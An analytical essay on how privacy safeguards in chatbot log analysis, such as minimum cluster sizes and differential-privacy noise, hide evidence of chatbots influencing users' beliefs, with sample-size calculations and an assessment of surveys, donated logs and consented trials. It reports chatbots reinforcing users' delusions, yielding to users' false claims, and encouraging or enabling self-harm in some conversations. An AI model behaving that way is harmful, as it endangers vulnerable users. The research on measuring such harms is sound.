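If the true rate doubled, the observed rate would rise from 0.068% to 0.086%, an increase of only 26%. Detecting that increase would take about 373,000 conversations in each period instead of 131,000. If the model also missed half the real cases, detection would take 1.2 million conversations in each period.

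A change in the false-positive rate is more dangerous, because a larger sample cannot correct it. If the rate rose from 0.050% to 0.068%, the results would look the same as if the true rate had doubled. This could happen if a new version of the chatbot wrote in a more emphatic style, or if the company updated the model that reads the transcripts.

Ruling out such errors takes many test conversations. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.05%, the company would need about 6,000 conversations known to contain no real case, and the model would have to get all of them right. To show that the rate is below 0.0018%, a tenth of the true rate in this example, it would need about 167,000.

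The classifier that Sharma and colleagues used flagged regretted actions in only 0.018% of conversations, so its false-positive rate across the whole dataset cannot have been as high as 0.05%. But it checked for regret only in the 13,172 conversations with action distortion potential, and a false-positive rate of 1% among those would account for about 130 of the roughly 270 reported cases. The true rate of regretted actions, before allowing for missed cases, would then be about 0.009%.

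### Repeat users and long searches

The calculations so far assume that every conversation came from a different person. Suppose instead that each person who regrets following a chatbot's advice mentions it in four conversations, all of which are in the data. An expected count of 24 then represents only six people, and its standard deviation is 9.8 instead of 4.9. To detect a doubling, the company would need about 523,000 conversations per period instead of 131,000. A single user could also add 20 cases and make the problem appear to have nearly doubled.

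Random sampling of conversations largely prevents this, but a company that samples users to follow slow changes in belief has to allow for it.

Searching many cells creates a different problem, which is false alarms. If an analyst tests 1,000 cells at the 5% level and nothing has changed in any of them, about 50 will still look significant. Repeated tests over time also produce false alarms. A company that tests one stable rate every week at the same level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weekly tests are independent.

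The simplest remedy is the **Bonferroni correction**, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, each result must be significant at the 0.005% level, and the factor of 2.8 rises to 4.9. Each cell then needs about three times as many conversations, or around 400,000 to detect a doubling. If all 1,000 cells are the same size, the whole study needs 400 million conversations in each period. Dividing the data into cells increases the required sample far more than correcting for the number of tests does.

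Less strict methods allow some false alarms but limit their share of the reported findings. They help when many cells have really changed, but are almost as strict as Bonferroni when only one has.

Laplace noise, which barely affected the factor for a single test, matters much more with many tests because it produces extreme values more often than a bell curve does. With 1,000 tests, the factor for Laplace noise alone is about 7.7, compared with 4.9 for errors that follow a bell curve. *SUP* (2025), a paper on running many private tests at once, reports finding no earlier study that measured how much privacy reduces power in this setting.

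Many tests on the same people also use up the privacy budget, and a company such as LinkedIn may run hundreds of experiments a day. *Privacy Aware Experimentation over Sensitive Groups* (Friedberg and Rogers, 2022) proposes randomising each person's recorded group once, then using that record in every later test of whether a change to the site affects some groups differently.

With two groups and ε = 1, the randomised record of group membership is correct 73% of the time. The company can then run as many tests as it likes without further loss of privacy about membership. Friedberg and Rogers also show that the usual confidence intervals miss the true difference between groups if analysts ignore the randomisation.

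The method works badly for a very small group. If 2% of users write in Welsh, only about 5% of the people recorded as Welsh speakers would really speak Welsh. A 10-point shift among the real Welsh speakers would produce a difference of less than half a point between the recorded groups. Detecting that difference would take about 77,000 users instead of 1,600, nearly as many as if the company had no language records at all.

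These problems multiply when they occur together. Suppose a company asks 20 questions about the same conversations, and one is about a rare event whose frequency has doubled from 0.018% to 0.036%. The classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and reported cases come in pairs from the same user. With a Bonferroni correction for the 20 questions, the company needs about 1.4 million conversations in each period, more than ten times the original 131,000, even without any privacy safeguards.

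With that many conversations, the expected counts are about 970 and 1,220, well above even a minimum of 500. If the 20 questions shared a total budget of ε = 1 per conversation, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of 28, compared with sampling error of 44 to 49. The company's main difficulty here is measuring the event accurately, and relaxing the privacy rules would help only a little.

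### What hides each kind of effect first

The first obstacle to detecting an effect depends on the effect's shape, and removing later obstacles helps little while the first remains. For example, reducing noise would not reveal a slight shift that nobody had measured.

| Shape of effect | What hides it first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slight shift in nearly everyone | Lack of belief scores from before and after | 350 people with accurate scores would reveal an effect of 0.15, but logs rarely contain such scores |
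| Large shift in a few people | Dilution among people who did not change | If 1% move by 2.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.025 |
| Shift confined to a small group | Minimum cell size | 32 Welsh speakers would reveal a 10-point shift, but a minimum of 50 hides their cell |
| Opposite shifts that cancel | Averaging | The average stays at zero in a sample of any size |
| Slow drift over many conversations | Sampling conversations separately | A sample of one in a hundred has a 0.6% chance of including two or more of the baker's twelve conversations |
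| Change in the rate of a rare event | Minimum count, then classifier error | A doubling from 24 cases to 47 stays below a minimum of 50 |

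## Ways to recover hidden effects and what they cost in privacy

Companies can recover some of the effects their safeguards hide, but no single method recovers them all. Lowering the minimum group size, for example, reveals smaller groups but doesn't show what users believed before they talked to the chatbot. Most methods also let someone learn more about individual users. How much that matters depends on who learns it, what they see and whether the users agreed.

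### Searching without minimums

Anthropic's safety runs already drop the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy auditor, and authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe how this worked before the 2024 US elections. A small model picked out conversations related to US politics or voting, Clio clustered them, and safety staff reviewed the clusters. Some clusters led to further Clio runs, then to limited reading of conversations, and in some cases to the removal of accounts.

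The same steps could help with the magnesium users. If the company screened for conversations about stopping prescribed medicines, it would no longer lose a cluster of 40 for being smaller than 50. Staff who opened a few conversations about postponed vaccinations could also see that the Harrow Lane Clinic came up in all of them. This kind of search reverses both suppression and redaction. But the transcripts would still not show what users believed at the start, and there would still be no comparison group. Tamkin and colleagues also caution that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

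Letting staff read conversations to find these effects would reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's safety staff may read conversations that its systems have flagged for breaking its rules, but holding a false belief about magnesium, for example, doesn't break them. Classifier errors would expose even more people. Suppose a classifier screens 1.5 million conversations, of which 720 contain a new or stronger false belief, as Sharma and colleagues estimated for their sample. If it finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, staff would have about 2,075 conversations to check, roughly 1,500 of them from people who had not adopted a false belief.

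### Letting outsiders choose the questions

Nobody outside the company can check the results of an internal search. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that researchers complain that AI companies release only the data they want people to see. Anthropic's pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR partly addressed this by giving outsiders control of the questions but not the data.

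Each team wrote its own facets, such as whether the chatbot ever pushes back on the user. Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per study, all from personal accounts in April and May 2026. Minimum cluster sizes still applied, but Anthropic does not state them.

Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it. They altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mainly to avoid revealing how people got around Claude's safeguards. The contracts let Anthropic object to a team's work on only four grounds: user privacy, the risk of helping rule-breakers, confidential information and accuracy. However, Anthropic's Societal Impacts team made the final decision about which data to share.

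This arrangement helps when an effect stays hidden because nobody at the company thought to ask about it. According to Anthropic, the Oxford team found that users pushed back more in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. This is closer to evidence of influence than a list of topics is, but it does not show whether the pushback or Claude's response came first. Anthropic also warns that Clio's published accuracy figures cover only conversation topics, not chatbot behaviour or users' emotions.

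Rare effects would remain difficult to detect. METR sampled conversations from before and after the release of a new Claude model to compare usage. A study of influence could copy this design, with 125,000 conversations from each period. At Sharma and colleagues' rate of 0.048%, about 60 of the earlier conversations would contain a new or stronger false belief. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the later count reached about 95, a 58% increase. Dividing the results among ten topics would leave about six cases in each before the release, probably too few to publish.

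The wording of a question can also make Claude report effects that don't exist. Anthropic gives the example of asking about every user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. If the question for a facet were how the user's beliefs had changed, and "not at all" weren't an allowed answer, Claude would probably find a change in every conversation.

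Because nobody could read the Claude conversations, the teams first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic removed one facet from Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted the clusters. A question about changed beliefs would be especially hard to test on WildChat. If such changes are as rare there as in Sharma and colleagues' data, 10,000 conversations would contain only about five.

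This method exposes users far less than an internal search does, but it cannot follow them over time because each study draws a new sample. Anthropic's privacy analysis relies partly on this separation between samples, and the company says it would reconsider the analysis if it supported long-term studies of the same users.

### Linking conversations to survey answers

A company can learn what users believe by asking them. For its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic linked about 9,700 people's survey answers about work to up to 20 randomly selected sessions per person. It left out anyone with fewer than five sessions.

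Selecting people first and then sampling their conversations makes slow changes much easier to see. Suppose the baker had 60 sessions over three months, twelve of them about magnesium. A random selection of 20 of those sessions would include at least two about magnesium about 96% of the time. If a company instead sampled one conversation in a hundred, the chance would be 0.6%.

Anthropic found that people who more often handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job security. Delegating work may have made them optimistic, or optimists may delegate more. The result barely changed when Anthropic accounted for how long people had used Claude, but it acknowledges that it cannot rule out the second explanation.

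Surveying the same people twice could show whether people who delegate more become more optimistic. But Anthropic (2026) said at the survey's launch that it invites a new group of users each month, so researchers can detect a change in average opinion but not which people changed.

In Anthropic's study of well-being, 28% of people answered a second survey, a rate at which about 2,760 of the 9,700 would respond. If 5% of them had discussed medicines with Claude, 138 people would remain, enough to detect an effect of about 0.24 standard deviations. Anthropic would need about 25,000 people in the first survey to detect an effect of 0.15. The results might still not apply to other users, because only 12% of the linked respondents were women and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

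Repeated surveys would also create a sensitive new record. The company would know what a person believed in May and in November, and could connect both answers to what they told the chatbot in between. Publishing only averages would keep readers from seeing individual answers, but it wouldn't prevent misuse inside the company.

A company can follow individual users without anyone reading their messages. OpenAI's study *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) linked 4,076 survey responses to accounts and followed some heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for about three months. Automated classifiers labelled their conversations for signs such as loneliness or emotional dependence, and the researchers stored the labels but not the conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs, which an average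 would hide. But a label such as "potentially dependent" is itself private information when the company can connect it to an account.

Even when texts are linked, a model may fail to detect a change. *LiFT* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a Reddit forum where people mark the replies that changed their minds. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one fairly small model scored 0.49 at recognising those replies, and 0.62 after special training on texts in time order. Larger models may do better, but a company would need to test them on the kind of change it wanted to find.

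### Chat histories that users donate

Researchers can see much more when users share their conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found participants through announcements, journalists, word of mouth and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI. They excluded chat logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The remaining logs contained 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations.

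After reading samples of the logs, the team developed 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". A Google model then checked every message against the codes, using the three previous messages as context. On 560 test messages, the model agreed with most human raters 78% of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement with them was 0.57 (1 is perfect), slightly below the humans' agreement with each other, 0.61. But for the code about chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, it was just 0.08, so counts for that code are unreliable.

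The logs contained sequences that a cluster description would leave out. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in about 56% of those cases, but encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used similar logs, also from 19 people, to study how users and chatbots influence each other. They modelled the log-odds that a user's next message endorses a delusion as

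α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂,

where α sets the user's starting tendency, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is that of the user's own. Each new delusional message raises the relevant z, which then shrinks by a factor of e^(−λ) with each turn. A similar equation covers the chatbot's messages.

For a typical participant with no recent delusional messages, the model's estimated chance of a delusional message is about 5%. One delusional message from the chatbot would raise it to about 15% before any of the influence fades. Users had a stronger immediate influence on chatbots, but it faded faster, and after about two turns the chatbot's influence on the user was greater. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest average influence, and once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to continue doing so.

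The model fitted the data significantly worse when Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user. This shows that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, but not that they cause it. For example, several nights without sleep might make someone increasingly delusional. The chatbot would echo the first signs, and its replies would then predict the later ones even if they had no effect. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that an experiment designed to induce delusions would be unethical.

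Both studies also selected people because something had gone wrong. Suppose 1,000 users receive the same flattering replies and two become delusional. If only those two donate their logs, researchers will find flattery in every log but have no logs from the 998 users who came to no harm. Researchers can therefore use such logs to learn what a harmful conversation can look like, but not to estimate how often one occurs.

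The people involved lose a lot of privacy because researchers read their intimate messages. These messages may also describe relatives, friends or doctors who never agreed to take part. Both teams removed identifying details and kept the transcripts private, and Mehta and colleagues plan to release only yes-or-no labels for the messages.

Broader collections avoid some of the selection problem. Guo describes the AI Observatory, which combines 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 users agreed to share. That is only about five conversations per user. At Sharma and colleagues' rate, the whole collection would contain about twelve cases of a new or stronger false belief.

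### Experiments with consent

Researchers can test whether a chatbot causes a change by randomly assigning volunteers to different versions of it. Phang and colleagues report such a trial, in which 981 people used different configurations of ChatGPT for 28 days. It measured loneliness, time spent with others, emotional dependence and problematic use, but not beliefs in general.

A similar trial could ask participants about their beliefs at the beginning and end. With 490 people in each of two groups, it could detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations in how much the groups' beliefs changed, where the standard deviation is that of the individual changes. That is well within the range that earlier persuasion experiments suggest. The magnesium claim could appear among thirty unrelated statements so that participants would not guess the purpose. Researchers would need only each person's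 group and two ratings. Little privacy would be lost, because volunteers would have agreed to give this information and nobody would need to read their conversations with the chatbot.

Such a trial would provide the missing starting beliefs and comparison group, but it would miss rare events. If a chatbot leads one user in a thousand to stop a treatment, a trial of 981 people would contain about one case. Volunteers may also differ from the people most at risk. Researchers cannot ethically give people a chatbot they expect to cause harm, but they can test a possible improvement. For example, half the participants might use the current version and half a version with stronger warnings about stopping medicines.

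### More conversations and fewer questions

A company can also keep all its safeguards but analyse more conversations, which can bring a rare pattern above the minimum. It would ask only a few questions, chosen in advance, so that each gets a larger share of the privacy budget.

The price of the analysis is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Analyzing the 9.1 million conversations per period needed to detect a 10% rise in regretted actions would cost about $4,400 at Clio's estimated 2024 rate, though the larger model that Sharma and colleagues used would cost more.

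Larger samples weaken the protection that comes from being left out. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the baker's twelve conversations is 11% if a company samples one conversation in a hundred, and 72% if it samples one in ten. No additional person needs to read the conversations, but an error in the summaries or descriptions could affect more users.

This method does not fix dilution, missing starting beliefs or classifier errors, and it cannot find an effect that nobody has thought to ask about. Donated logs could suggest effects to look for, which the company could then count in a larger private sample. Mehta and colleagues suggest something similar for their model, which needs only a yes-or-no label for each message. A Clio-style pipeline could produce those labels without releasing any text, but it would have to label messages in order instead of summarizing the whole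 conversation.

### The case for relaxing the safeguards

Some effects stay hidden under all these methods unless companies examine small groups or individual users more closely. The argument for doing so is that chatbot influence can cause serious harm, aggregate statistics miss it, and nothing less intrusive would find it.

The evidence of serious harm comes mostly from extreme cases. One of the 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* died by suicide. Slight shifts could also matter when they affect millions of people. But influence is not harmful in itself, since any good explanation changes what someone believes, and chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories. A company that searches for harmful influence must decide which beliefs are false or bad for the user. Few people would want it to make that decision about politics or religion. Supporters of such searches can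 avoid much of this problem by looking only for dangerous actions, such as stopping a prescribed drug, but this justifies only a much narrower search.

Aggregates miss many effects, but sometimes only because nobody has asked the right question. Sharma and colleagues' direct questions about false beliefs, for instance, produced totals that identified nobody. Supporters of closer monitoring can reply that this works only when a change is common enough to count and clear enough to appear in one transcript. It would not reveal the baker's slow drift or a rumour about one clinic. These cases call for different exceptions, and neither justifies relaxing every safeguard. The company would have to link one person's conversations to see the drift, and keep the clinic's name and perhaps lower its aggregation threshold to see the rumour.

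The claim that nothing less intrusive would work is weakest when someone already suspects a particular problem. A company worried about magnesium could ask its own chatbot about it a thousand times, using invented users who object as the baker did, and count how often the chatbot gives in. This test would use no user data. If the chatbot often gave in, an experiment with volunteers could measure the effect on their beliefs.

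The claim is stronger for problems nobody expects, because nobody would run the test without a reason to suspect magnesium. Mehta and colleagues also point out that simulated users depend on assumptions about how real people behave. Someone who is developing a delusion may not volunteer for a study or recognise that anything is wrong.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* proposes an intermediate step in which companies would share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. Reports from users and their families could supply some of these cases without anyone monitoring other conversations. But reports would miss changes that nobody noticed, and finding borderline cases in the logs would again require searching them.

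Even if all three premises were true, watching individuals for changes of belief would still be an intrusion. If a system can detect that someone has come to believe in magnesium, a small change to the question would let it detect that someone has turned against the government. Officials might demand the results, and outside experts discussed government access with Tamkin and colleagues during Clio's development. A company could also use the results to make its chatbot more persuasive. Mehta and colleagues warn that methods like theirs could help someone profile vulnerable users or exploit them at their weakest moments. They add that automated labels could lead to stigma or account restrictions, and that classifiers may mistake religious statements or jokes for delusions. People who knew about the monitoring might stop confiding in the chatbot, including those with nobody else to talk to.

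Supporters of searching logs for changed beliefs can answer that companies already have much of this power, since they hold the logs and investigate accounts to stop spam. It seems odd to accept that for spam but not for people who may be about to stop taking their heart medicine. But a spam investigation concerns people who appear to have broken the rules, while a search for changed beliefs concerns people who have broken none. The search also has no obvious end, whereas a spam investigation can end when the company removes the accounts.

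The argument supports narrow exceptions better than relaxing the minimum for every search. A company could search with no minimum group size for users who report stopping a prescribed drug on the chatbot's advice, and let an outside body check what its staff looked at. The search could find any of the forty magnesium users who mentioned stopping their tablets, and engineers could correct the chatbot's answer without knowing who those users were. To warn them, the company would have to keep their chats linked to their accounts and contact them about something they had said in private. Some would resent that, but for someone who had stopped taking blood-pressure tablets, the warning could matter more than the intrusion.
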